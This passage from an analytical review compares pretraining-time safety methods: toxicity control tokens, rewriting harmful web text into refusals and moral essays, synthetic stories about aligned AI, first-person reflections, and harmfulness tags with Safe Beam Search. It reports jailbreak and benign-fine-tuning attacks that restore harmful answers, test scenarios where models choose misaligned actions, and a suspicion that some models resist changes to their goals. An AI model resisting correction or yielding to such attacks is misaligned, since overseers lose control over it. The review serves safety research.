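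The code results also cast doubt on using divergence to judge capability. For code, the researchers measured divergence from Codex, an OpenAI programming model, instead of GPT-3. The filtered model diverged from Codex the most, yet it was the only feedback-trained model that matched plain imitation when given 100 attempts.

### Labels written in English

NVIDIA researchers Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, using ordinary words as labels instead of special tokens. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion weights, each on either 96 million or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens. The longer runs covered about 300 billion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used.

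Perspective API scored every sample for toxicity. Only 4.1% scored 0.5 or more, and 34.6% scored below 0.1. The researchers tried two kinds of label:

- MEDA puts a number at the start of the sample: "toxicity: 0.1" if the score is below 0.1, and "toxicity: 0.5" if it is 0.5 or higher.
- INST puts a phrase there, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:", or its toxic counterpart.

Samples with scores in between got no label. The researchers also left some samples at the extremes unlabelled, so that the model would see some toxic and some clean text in its ordinary form. Both methods labelled 90% of the toxic samples, or 3.7% of the corpus. MEDA labelled half of the clean samples and INST labelled 90% of them. In total, MEDA labelled about 21% of samples and INST about 35%.

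The researchers compared these methods with a generous form of deletion. Their filter replaced samples that scored 0.5 or more with fresh non-toxic ones, so filtering neither shrank the training set nor required extra repetition of the data.

A label on 2,000 tokens is much coarser than a label on a sentence, and the score behind it depends on how the text is split. One document of about 9,900 characters scored 0.085 as a whole, but averaged 0.243 when the researchers split it into pieces of 5,000 characters. Only the lower score would make the document eligible for a non-toxic label.

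### With and without the label

The main test used about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity probability. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the longer training run, plain imitation gave 0.37 and filtering gave 0.31. INST gave 0.14 with the non-toxic phrase before the prompt and 0.34 without it.

The averages over all four models show the same pattern:

| Method | Fall in toxicity probability, no label at generation | Fall with the non-toxic label |
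|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 17% | none available |
| MEDA | 11% | 54% |
| INST | 8% | 61% |

Most of the benefit of marking therefore appears only when someone supplies the label. That fits the mixture account, since an unlabelled prompt leaves the model to infer which kind of text comes next. Filtering changes what the model writes by default. On these figures, a developer who runs the model and controls every prompt would get more from marking, while one who publishes the weights would get more from filtering, because other people can't be relied on to include the label.

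It is less clear how much of the 61% comes from training on labels. INST's label is plain English, so even a model that never trained on it might produce less toxic text after reading "This is a non-toxic post". Prabhumoye and colleagues do not report testing the plain or the filtered model with that phrase in front of the prompt. Wikipedia's address also lowered toxicity in the standard model that Gao and colleagues tested, so some of INST's advantage probably comes from ordinary prompting. A filtered model given the same phrase might have narrowed the gap.

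The filter was also lenient. In the smallest configuration, it cut toxicity probability by 18.5% at a threshold of 0.5, 31% at 0.4 and 37% at 0.35, with little change in the average on language benchmarks. INST still achieved a much larger cut, 59%, but the headline comparison of 61% with 17% exaggerates the difference between the two approaches. The researchers stopped at 0.35 because clean replacement text would have become hard to find, a practical limit on deletion with replacement that marking avoids.

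Li and colleagues later used MEDA and INST as baselines for their own method.

### How much of the corpus needs a label

Labelling only part of the corpus works surprisingly well and leaves the model some unlabelled text to learn from. Prabhumoye and colleagues held the share of samples with a toxic label at 3.7% and varied the share with a non-toxic label. The figures below are averages over the short and long training runs, with the non-toxic label supplied at generation.

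| Share of corpus with a non-toxic label | Fall in toxicity probability, 357 million weights | Fall in toxicity probability, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 32% | 56% |
| 17.3% | 51% | 60% |
| 31.1% | 60% | 63% |

The larger model got most of the benefit from very few labels. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label only a small part of a very large corpus, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

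The same experiments weaken the claim that instructions make better labels than numbers. INST looks stronger than MEDA in the main results, but it had nearly twice as many non-toxic labels. In the smallest configuration, when the researchers gave MEDA as many labels as INST, the two cut toxicity probability by 60% and 59%. They kept the lower share of labels for MEDA because it gave a better average over all their tests, but that average included a bias-detection score on which the more heavily labelled MEDA model did worse than random guessing.

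In one comparison, MEDA reduced toxicity probability by 36% with two fixed values but by only 7% with Perspective's raw scores to two decimal places. Finer labels sped up training for Fan and colleagues, but they may not suit steering. If each score appears before only a few samples, the model sees fewer examples of the label the developer will use at generation than it would with two labels.

### Benchmarks and the detection of bias

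None of the methods changed general ability much. On five reading and common-sense benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt and no toxicity label, the average change was under 1% for filtering, MEDA and INST. The largest loss in any of the four configurations was 1.3%, for INST. Adding the non-toxic label before a separate text-generation task did not consistently reduce performance either.

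Filtering made the model better at recognizing abuse. On four questions about short texts, such as whether a text is offensive or intentionally insulting, it improved the average by 2.5%, compared with 1.4% for MEDA and 1.3% for INST. Prabhumoye and colleagues had also expected filtering to make the model worse at this, since it would have seen less abuse.

These gains mean very little because the plain models could hardly do the task, so there was almost no ability for deletion to remove. The plain models scored between 50.0 and 53.8 on area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen offensive text above a randomly chosen inoffensive one. Guessing would score 50.

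*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested models that could identify toxic text. When trained on the full dataset, they scored between 84 and 91 on four tests of toxicity identification. Filtering toxic text out of the Pile made the model worse at identifying toxicity and less prone to generate it, and filtering another web corpus, C4, had the same effects. The NVIDIA team had predicted the loss in identification, and these results are better evidence for it than their own test.

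NVIDIA also tested deletion without replacement in another pair of models. Removing the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5 cut toxicity probability by only 4.6%. The benchmark average fell by 1% and the bias-detection score by 8%, but the bias-detection score started near 50, so the drop put it below chance and is mostly noise. This filter worked on whole documents and removed less text than the main filter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of replacement.

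The researchers also trained models with 8.3 billion weights. INST with its label cut toxicity probability by 69.5%, from 0.35 to 0.11. Filtering cut it by 19.6%, and INST without its label by 13.4%. On bias detection, the plain model scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7. Filtering and INST improved bias detection by about the same amount, which doesn't support the idea that a model must train on abuse to recognize it.

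### PaLM 2

Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, the family of language models it announced in May 2023. According to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances*, the tokens allow control over toxicity while the model generates text, with "no additional overhead". This is useful for a company serving many users, because a control token adds one item to the prompt, whereas some rival methods run a second model at every step to adjust the probabilities for the next word.

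Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This agrees with NVIDIA's experiments on partial labelling, and PaLM 2 is a much more important model. Google's product page, *PaLM 2*, describes "built-in control over toxic generation" and lists better classification of toxic text in many languages as another new ability. Google doesn't say that the control tokens explain both abilities, a link that would strengthen the case for marking.

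Google's use of labels in PaLM 2 shows that a large developer considered them practical enough for a model it offered to customers. Testing whether labels work better than deletion would require a comparison with a PaLM 2 trained on filtered text, and neither Google's page nor Synced's summary describes one.

Google evidently kept the general method and uses it alongside deletion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures, directly after dataset filtering, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) repeats the list seven months later. Neither card explains what the labels mark or how much they help, so the term may mean something quite different from PaLM 2's toxicity tokens.

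### When the labelling classifier also scores the result

Korbak and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA, and Google all labeled training text and used the labels to steer the finished model. The first two teams reported detailed figures, and both found that the method greatly reduced measured toxicity with little loss of general ability. However, each team scored its model's output with the same classifier it had used to choose the labels. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective.

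A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1.25% of a plain model's samples are abusive. The classifier catches the abuse in 1% of samples and misses it in the other 0.25%, where it is coded or politely worded. In training, the missed abuse gets the same labels as harmless text, so the good token does nothing to discourage it. If the token cuts measured abuse by a factor of 13, to 0.08%, the true rate falls from 1.25% to 0.33%, which is less than a factor of four.

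Filtering has the same problem. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which tests other ways to reduce toxicity, uses Detoxify both to filter its training data and to evaluate the results, and acknowledges that this is the best case for the defender. Since marking and filtering both benefit, their ranking is more trustworthy than the size of either effect. The ranking could still be wrong, because labelling every sentence reproduces the classifier's judgements, including its mistakes, more closely than filtering whole documents does.

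Prabhumoye and colleagues defend their use of Perspective by citing earlier work in which its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings. This is reassuring about Perspective in general, but less so for a model trained on its labels, because any abuse left in that model's output will tend to be the kind Perspective misses. Human ratings of the labelled models' output would have measured its toxicity directly.

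Gao and colleagues provide a partial check. They used Detoxify to measure the effect of Wikipedia's address, and web addresses don't depend on that classifier. Their result shows that a label can steer a model away from abuse even when the scorer wasn't used to choose the label, but it doesn't show how much of the thirteenfold drop would remain under an independent scorer.

Code style largely avoids the circularity because the style checker applies written rules, and compliance with those rules is exactly what the researchers wanted. Filtering won on this task, which had the most reliable scorer, and that counts against marking.

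The NVIDIA results will also be hard to replicate. Perspective's developers updated its models regularly, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable, and the service is about to close. Anyone who repeats the experiment will have to label and score with something else, which might lead them to use a different tool for each task.

INST's advantage grew slightly from 357 million to 8.3 billion weights, so there is no sign that labels stop steering models as they get bigger. There is much less evidence that undesirable text teaches a model something extra. In Korbak and colleagues' work, the direct evidence is a GLUE advantage over filtering of about a point or less, in a model with 124 million weights. A larger model might learn far more from the text that a filter removes, or it might learn the same things from the clean text that remains.

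## The case for rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues reword web pages so that, before post-training begins, a model trains on refusals and on text that presents dangerous subjects with an explanation. Deletion and marking don't change a page's wording.

Their analogy is a child's upbringing. Parents shelter small children from violence and injustice, schools later introduce both with explanations, and along the way children learn to say no. They use the name "Outer Onion Hypothesis" for their view that post-training only hides what a model has absorbed.

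That hypothesis alone supports deleting harmful text at least as well as rewriting it. To prefer rewriting, one must also believe that leaving the model ignorant of the subject has drawbacks, either because the subject is worth knowing or because a model never trained on harmful material responds badly to it.

### From safety score to new text

GPT-4o-mini first graded a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and gave a short reason for each grade. Two cheaper models then scored the corpus: Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that follows the same written rubric, and a small classifier fine-tuned on graded examples. The higher of the two scores determines how the text is handled.

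| Score | Typical content under the rubric | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | Stays as it is |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a passing mention of alcohol | Rewriting |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, amateur medical or financial advice | Rewriting |
| 3 | Stereotypes, suggestive themes, moderate violence | Rewriting |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Refusal dialogue, then essay |
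| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private data | Refusal dialogue, then essay |

A text gets the highest level that any part of it reaches. The Mill Bridge page would probably score 2 or 3 because of its one insult, and the language model would then also rewrite the news about the ring road and the public meeting.

Scoring this way flags a lot of harmless text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the released classifier, without the second scorer, on a different web corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. Claude also gave a 5 to about 2.7% of them, and gave 61% a 0 or 1. Typical false positives were domain-registration records, spam and source code. A false positive does little damage when the text is only gently rewritten. But at scores 4 and 5, a language model has to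 write a harmful request based on the text, and if the text contains nothing harmful, the model has to make something up.

For scores 1 to 3, the software picks one of 12 prompts at random and sends it with the text to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Each prompt asks for a format such as a podcast episode, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and child, typically for middle-school pupils. Llama has to keep the core ideas, explain next to each sensitive idea why it is sensitive, and write sentences that would be harmless if quoted out of context. The resulting corpus, *SafeWeb*, has about 100 billion tokens.

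Maini and colleagues tried several prompts for rewriting harmful text. When they asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, the output left out important facts. When they asked for an educational rephrasing, the text was wordier and still had gaps. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better.

One of the paper's examples starts from a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent connects it with racism and explains that it records a painful part of American history. The paper prints only the start of this conversation. That part adds a moral frame but omits the city, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

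Text that scores 4 or 5 becomes a conversation in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses. The refusal follows five rules:

1. Acknowledge the request without judging the person.
2. Make it clear that the answer is no.
3. Explain briefly what is wrong with the request.
4. Offer a constructive alternative where one exists.
5. Stay respectful and educational throughout.

These dialogues make up *RefuseWeb*. Before training, the software replaces the speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. Maini and colleagues give diversity and realism as their reasons, but the replacement can also keep the model from tying refusals to one label. If every refusal followed the word "Assistant", the model could learn that a speaker with that label tends to refuse, and it might stop refusing when a developer formats conversations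 differently. When the refusing speaker is a teacher in one dialogue and Daniel in the next, the harmful request is the only dependable cue.

Minder and colleagues saw that refusals can be fragile when they depend on a chat format. Their models learned to refuse in post-training under one format, and all of them became much easier to attack when the researchers switched to plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. The new format also opened with five questions and direct answers, which may itself have encouraged the models to answer. Nobody has tested the label change separately, so its contribution is a guess.

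For the third corpus, *Moral Education*, Llama turns the refusal dialogues into short articles about the principle behind each refusal. The articles are in the third person and imitate ethics blogs and educational websites. A dialogue in which someone declines to write insults about councillors might become a page on how to criticize officials without abuse.

### What each addition did

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights using the recipe for SmolLM2, an open family of small models. The ordinary part of the corpus was educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, about a tenth of which was refusal training. After that, almost none of them gave harmful answers to direct requests. Differences between the models appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K.

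| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The safe-only model did worse than the model trained on everything, which the researchers attribute to its never having seen unsafe patterns. The three synthetic corpora together then cut the rate by more than half. (Harmfulness tags, with a decoding method built around them, lowered it further.)

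Moral education brought the smallest gain by the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as the largest. It produced a reduction of 5.1 points, while refusals produced one of 8.5. Rewriting produced a reduction of 10.2 points compared with the safe-only model, or 5.2 compared with raw data.

Even this ranking depends on the order of the steps. Each model keeps everything the previous one had, and the essays retell the refusal dialogues, so much of the essays' content was already in the training data when they were added. If the researchers had added the essays first, the refusal dialogues might have appeared to contribute less than the essays.

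Another problem is that every step after the second row adds text written by a language model. Llama has had safety training, which probably has some effect on the style of whatever it writes, even a podcast script about volcanoes. A model trained on billions of tokens of such text is partly learning to imitate a polite assistant. The experiment has no comparison model trained on the same amount of Llama's writing about harmless subjects, which would help separate this effect from the benefit of explaining harm.

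The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test. In both, someone asks for something harmful and the other party has to respond. The prompt used to create RefuseWeb lists eight categories of harm, including malware, fraud and harassment. All eight are among the ten categories in JailbreakBench, one of the four sets of test requests. So part of the 8.5-point drop may come from practice with the test's format.

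Resemblance can't fully explain the effect, though, because the moral education articles contain no dialogue and still lowered the rate. Maini and colleagues also tested base models with unfinished texts instead of requests, and the attack success rate was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. This comparison tests all the safety measures together, so it can't isolate the effect of the refusals, but it does show a benefit outside the question-and-answer format.

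The paper reports one figure for each corpus, with no error bars or repeated pretraining runs. If the test had 500 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would give the difference between a model at 25% and one at 20% a standard error of about 2.6 points. Variation between training runs would add to this error. The overall fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the evidence for the last step alone is much weaker.

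*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reused all three corpora to train new models of the same size. The safe-only base model was again the least safe under ordinary sampling. The paper reports the spread over five random seeds, but there is no spread under a decoding method with no randomness, so the seeds seem to cover the sampling of answers and not fresh training runs. Largely the same team ran this study with the same synthetic text, so a stronger check would come from an independent group that generated its own rewrites.

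### Whether rewriting preserves knowledge

The benchmark averages stayed within a point of each other, so none of the treatments visibly damaged the model. But some of these tests could hardly have shown damage, because the models scored close to chance. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, they scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, and guessing would give 20%. On MMLU, which has four options, they scored between 27.1% and 28.8%, and guessing would give 25%.

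TriviaQA is more informative because its questions require facts and have no answer options to guess from. If rewriting saves knowledge that deletion loses, the score should recover when the rewritten text is added. It fell instead, from 34.6% to 33.0%, as one would expect if many rewrites resemble the opening of the Duluth conversation. Sam and colleagues found the opposite, with a score of 12.7% when the synthetic corpora were present from the start and 6.0% with safe text only. The two papers' scores are so far apart that they are very unlikely to have used the same test. Whether rewriting saves this knowledge remains an open question, which should be tested directly on facts from the rewritten pages.

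### When the facts themselves are dangerous

Rewriting a page that treats a lynching as a curiosity so that it explains the lynching removes most of the harm, but a warning that a certain combination of drugs is dangerous still contains the dangerous fact. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world around cases like the drug warning, where the fact itself is dangerous.

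Their world contains invented links between drugs and health outcomes. A sentence can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only backward sentences about bad outcomes count as harmful, because they answer someone who wants to hurt another person. Forward sentences about bad outcomes are ordinary side-effect warnings. The researchers trained models with 135 million weights on different versions of this corpus, then tried to extract harmful answers by writing the first word or so of the answer for the models or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

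| Treatment of harmful sentences | Harmful answers after a supplied opening | Harmful answers after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Deleting the harmful text didn't work well, because the models could still work out the harmful answers by reversing the side-effect warnings. Rewriting did even worse, which makes sense because a warning attached to a harmful sentence still connects the outcome with the drug. Deleting every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

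The models were tiny and the rewrites came from templates, whereas Llama can omit details it classifies as too dangerous. Even so, the result is a serious objection to using rewriting for hazardous technical knowledge. Instructing the model to keep all the core ideas is reckless when the text is about poisons, though it is sensible for history.

Li, Tang and colleagues prefer to insert a verdict, safe or unsafe, after each stretch of text, so that the model learns to judge what it has just written. Combined with deletion and matching post-training, these verdicts cut harmful answers after benign fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75%.

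### Stories about well-behaved AI

Refusal dialogues show a model how a speaker should respond to a bad request. Other synthetic text can show how an AI system should act when it has power or an incentive to deceive. The web contains many depictions of AI systems behaving badly, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers about scheming models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such material makes a model more likely to choose badly when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

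The 4,174 test questions were written with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation, such as designing a successor system, and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, language models produced news articles, lectures, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

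The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, synthetic documents made up roughly 1% of the text. The table shows how often the base models made misaligned choices.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
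| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones and disrupted the pretraining data less. The filter flagged 9.3% of the data, while the added documents amounted to about 1%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

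The first column is close to teaching to the test, because the documents were based on the questions the model later answered. The textbook column is a fairer measure, and it also shows the effect. Even so, those questions have the same author and two-option format. A model could do well by learning that, in such stories, the AI picks the option that keeps humans informed.

The aligned documents also reduced capability. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, and the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per corpus, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

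A larger test gave much weaker results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of these documents between pretraining and reasoning training. One copy got the aligned documents, another got the misaligned documents, and a third skipped the step. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In tests based on conversations, the first two copies usually scored at least as high as the third, and which set of documents a copy had read rarely mattered. In tests of the model as an agent, all three had about the same average score.

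OpenAI suggests that the documents may help simply by making alignment more prominent. That would also fit an odd result from Tice and colleagues, whose model trained with misaligned documents behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. OpenAI added only about 340 million tokens, late in training, so its experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from adding more of them throughout pretraining. But the experiment does suggest that the drop from 45% to 9% is a poor guide to how a deployed model would behave.

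Developers use the approach anyway. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, a written statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The company reports that this step, along with later training, lowers the rate of misaligned behavior in test scenarios unlike the training data.

### Reflections in the first person

In all of these documents, the model reads about someone else's good conduct. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes rewriting training data in the first person, as lived experience, so that a model learns values together with facts and skills. Minder and colleagues tried a modest version of this idea by leaving the web pages intact and inserting short comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted.

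They took every document that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' classifier and added an equal volume of harmless documents, which together made up about a tenth of the corpus. For each document, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a reflection of about 53 tokens, guided by a constitution of 35 articles. On the Mill Bridge page, a reflection after the third sentence might be: "I can see why people are angry about the traffic, but calling voters parasites denies them basic respect." A special token introduces each reflection. Training hides the reflection from the rest of the page, so the model never learns to continue a web page from the assistant's comments.

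The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text. The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then gave every model the same 300,000 conversations, with answers in the assistant's voice. On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, where guessing would score 25%, the model with reflections scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%. In moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the model with reflections chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary model.

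Almost none of this was visible right after pretraining. On the constitution test the base models scored 52.1% and 49.3%, a gap that could easily be chance, and in the dilemmas they were 2.8 points apart. The advantage appeared once post-training used the same voice and values. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead, most of the extra benefit in the dilemmas disappeared. So the reflections prepared the model for a particular kind of post-training and did little by themselves. A developer who releases a base model for others to post-train can't rely on the reflections to improve the final model.

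Some of the smaller experiments are relevant to the choice of format in Maini and colleagues' corpora. In models with 1.7 billion weights, third-person reflections barely improved scores on the constitution test over using no reflections, though they made the models slightly harder to attack. Reflections that explained a refusal helped in the dilemmas but did worse than ordinary reflections on the constitution test and against attacks. These results are weak evidence against third-person moral essays, because the best model of that size scored only 37% on the constitution test and the ordinary one 26%, which left little room for any format to stand out.

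One exception was the dilemmas that test whether an AI would resist people's attempts to change its behavior or goals, where the ordinary model did best. A model trained to judge everything by its own principles may be more likely to resist changes to them. This is only a suspicion, because there was one training run per corpus, but developers who want a model to accept correction should check for it.

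The reflections also did not protect refusals from later training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples, and the attack success rate on one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models that had seen reflections throughout pretraining showed no clear advantage. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

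## Harmfulness tags that the model learns to predict

A *harmfulness tag* is a special token that Maini and colleagues insert at various points in unsafe training text, and never in safe text, so that the model learns to predict it where text is unsafe. Each tag is a single token, whereas a written reflection on a passage takes dozens.

In the corpus, a tag looks much like a control token. During generation, a developer using control tokens puts the good token in the prompt as context for the model. With tags, the prompt stays unchanged, and the software checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next, treating a high value as a warning. Maini and colleagues' decoding method, Safe Beam Search, depends on this prediction. Korbak and colleagues' models also learned to predict their labels, but the researchers blocked the labels during generation.

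### Where the tags go

The procedure copies an unsafe passage word by word, inserting the tag before each word after the first with a probability of 5%, so a 200-word passage gets about ten tags. For example, the insult on the Mill Bridge page might become "Everyone who voted TAG for this is a brainless parasite." The original wording stays in the corpus, and the training loss doesn't need to change because the tag is just another token to predict.

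Since the placement is random, nothing in the wording reveals which gap holds a tag. If the text so far contains no tag, a perfect predictor would give every gap

$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text}) = 0.05 \times p(\text{passage is unsafe} \mid \text{text})$$

The tag's probability is therefore a twentieth of the model's estimate that the passage is unsafe. Tags also appear in harmless sentences before the harmful one, which trains the model to raise its estimate early if the opening suggests that harmful content will follow.

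Random placement has an awkward side effect, though. A long stretch without a tag is itself evidence that a passage is safe. Suppose the wording alone suggests a probability $u$ that the passage is unsafe. After $n$ words without a tag, the perfect predictor's estimate falls to

$$\frac{u \times 0.95^n}{u \times 0.95^n + (1-u)}$$

With $u = 0.9$, the tag's probability would start at 0.045, fall to about 0.02 after 50 words and reach 0.0025 after 100. A real network only approximates this, but nobody inserts tags while the model is writing, so the tag's probability could keep falling as a harmful answer gets longer. Comparing candidates of the same length largely avoids the problem, because the decay affects all of them and leaves their order unchanged.

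Tagging continues in instruction tuning, where Maini and colleagues add a small fraction (10%) of tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, so that the model keeps interpreting the tag correctly. Since tags never go into safe text, these completions are presumably harmful answers, so they would also train the model a little to write such answers.

### How many tags to insert

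Maini and colleagues tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, each time alongside the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education. Tagging 5% of positions gave the lowest attack success rate, which they attribute to a balance between a sparse signal and a strong one. They don't report the attack success rates for the three settings, so the advantage could be tiny.

More tags might not help because, once the first tag has appeared, the model can predict later ones from it without assessing the wording. During generation there is normally no earlier tag, so the useful training comes from the text before the first tag. That text averages about 33 words at a 3% tag rate, 20 words at 5% and 10 words at 10%. A lower rate lengthens it but gives the model fewer tags to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation.

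### Safe Beam Search step by step

Ordinary sampling writes one text, a token at a time. *Beam search* keeps several unfinished texts, called beams, and extends them in parallel. Each beam has a running score, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Safe Beam Search adds a check on the tag. With $k$ beams, each step goes as follows:

1. Extend every beam with each of its $N$ likeliest next tokens, which gives $kN$ candidates, and update their scores.
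2. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the $k$ candidates with the best scores among the rest.

When the text is finished, the search returns the beam with the best score. It uses the tag probability only to decide which candidates to consider, not to compute the score.

An invented example has two beams, "Everyone who voted for this is a" and "Everyone who voted for this should", each with two extensions. Log-probabilities are in base 10, so a score of −1 means a probability of one in ten.

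| Candidate | Ending | Log-probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "is a fool" | −1.0 | 0.20 | keeps | drops |
| B | "should explain" | −1.2 | 0.02 | keeps | keeps |
| C | "is a parasite" | −1.5 | 0.30 | drops | drops |
| D | "should attend" | −2.0 | 0.01 | drops | keeps |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B because they are the most likely. The safe version first removes C and A, which leaves B and D, even though D is only a tenth as likely as A.

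The tag check passes two of the four candidates, and the search keeps two, so the scores did not affect which candidates survived this step. With three extensions per beam, three of six candidates would pass the check, and the search would then drop the least likely of those three. A perfect predictor would give lower tag probabilities than those in the table, because its values could not exceed 0.05. Dividing the table's probabilities by ten would not change the choice, because the search uses only their order.

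Sam and colleagues followed the same settings and ran the search with 10 beams for up to 256 tokens. The model sometimes produces the tag itself, which they treat as a *short circuit* in which generation stops and a service could replace the answer with a stock refusal.

### How much the tag adds, and how much the search

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates at three stages.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary sampling | Safety pretraining, Safe Beam Search |
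|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The last figure is the paper's main result, which Maini and colleagues give as 8.4% in the abstract. The base model's fourfold improvement also depends on the search, because under ordinary sampling the safety-pretrained base model still completed more than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

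After benign fine-tuning, the total fall is 30.5 percentage points. The synthetic text accounts for 15.8 and the step to Safe Beam Search for 14.7. This split is slightly uncertain because the middle figure is 23.0% in the paper's charts but 20.0% in its text. If 20.0% is correct, the step to Safe Beam Search would account for 11.7 points.

That last step is harder to divide between the tag and the search. The chart that adds the synthetic corpora one at a time also ends at 23.0%, which suggests that the middle column describes a model trained without tags. In that case, the last step combines tagged training with a new decoding method, and these figures don't isolate the effect of either. If the middle column instead describes a tagged model, the tags had no effect until the search used them. Either way, these results provide no evidence that tags make a model safer under ordinary sampling.

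Safe Beam Search differs from the ordinary decoding method in more than its use of tags. The ordinary results come from random sampling among the ten most likely tokens, averaged over five samples, while Safe Beam Search is deterministic and searches for a high-probability text. For a model with refusal training, a likely answer to a harmful request may well be a refusal, so plain beam search might have lowered the attack success rate without any tag. Running the tagged model with plain beam search, or with a version that drops a random half of the candidates, would measure this effect. Neither paper reports such a test.

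There is some evidence that tagged training changes the network. Sam and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to tell safe web text from harmful text. The probes worked best on models trained with tags from the start. The effect was small. For the base models, the chart's axis runs only from 0.785 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A clearer separation between safe and harmful text inside the network should help the search rank its candidates, but it doesn't stop the model from writing harmful ones.

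The search also seems to need a well-learned tag. When Maini and colleagues taught the tag only in instruction tuning, the rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%, although that model also hadn't been trained on the synthetic corpora. Most plausibly, the search produces most of the last step's effect, and tagged pretraining gives it a usable signal.

### What one token of look-ahead can miss

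The search looks only one token ahead, but the harmfulness tag's probability reflects the whole passage, including parts the model hasn't written yet. If the model has learned that a certain opening usually leads to abuse, that probability can rise before the first insult.

A harmful request is more difficult because it raises the probability of the harmfulness tag for every candidate. The search then has to distinguish refusals from harmful answers by their first few tokens. If refusals aren't among the most likely extensions, or if the search drops them early, it can't recover them later. All the beams may then contain harmful answers, and the search will still keep the half with the lower tag probabilities.

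Words that span several tokens may cause another problem. Maini and colleagues' pseudocode inserts tags only between words, while Sam and colleagues describe insertion at any token position. Under the first rule, a tag never follows part of a word, so a candidate that ends in "para", the start of "parasite", would get a very low tag probability whether or not it is harmful.

### The price of checking every candidate

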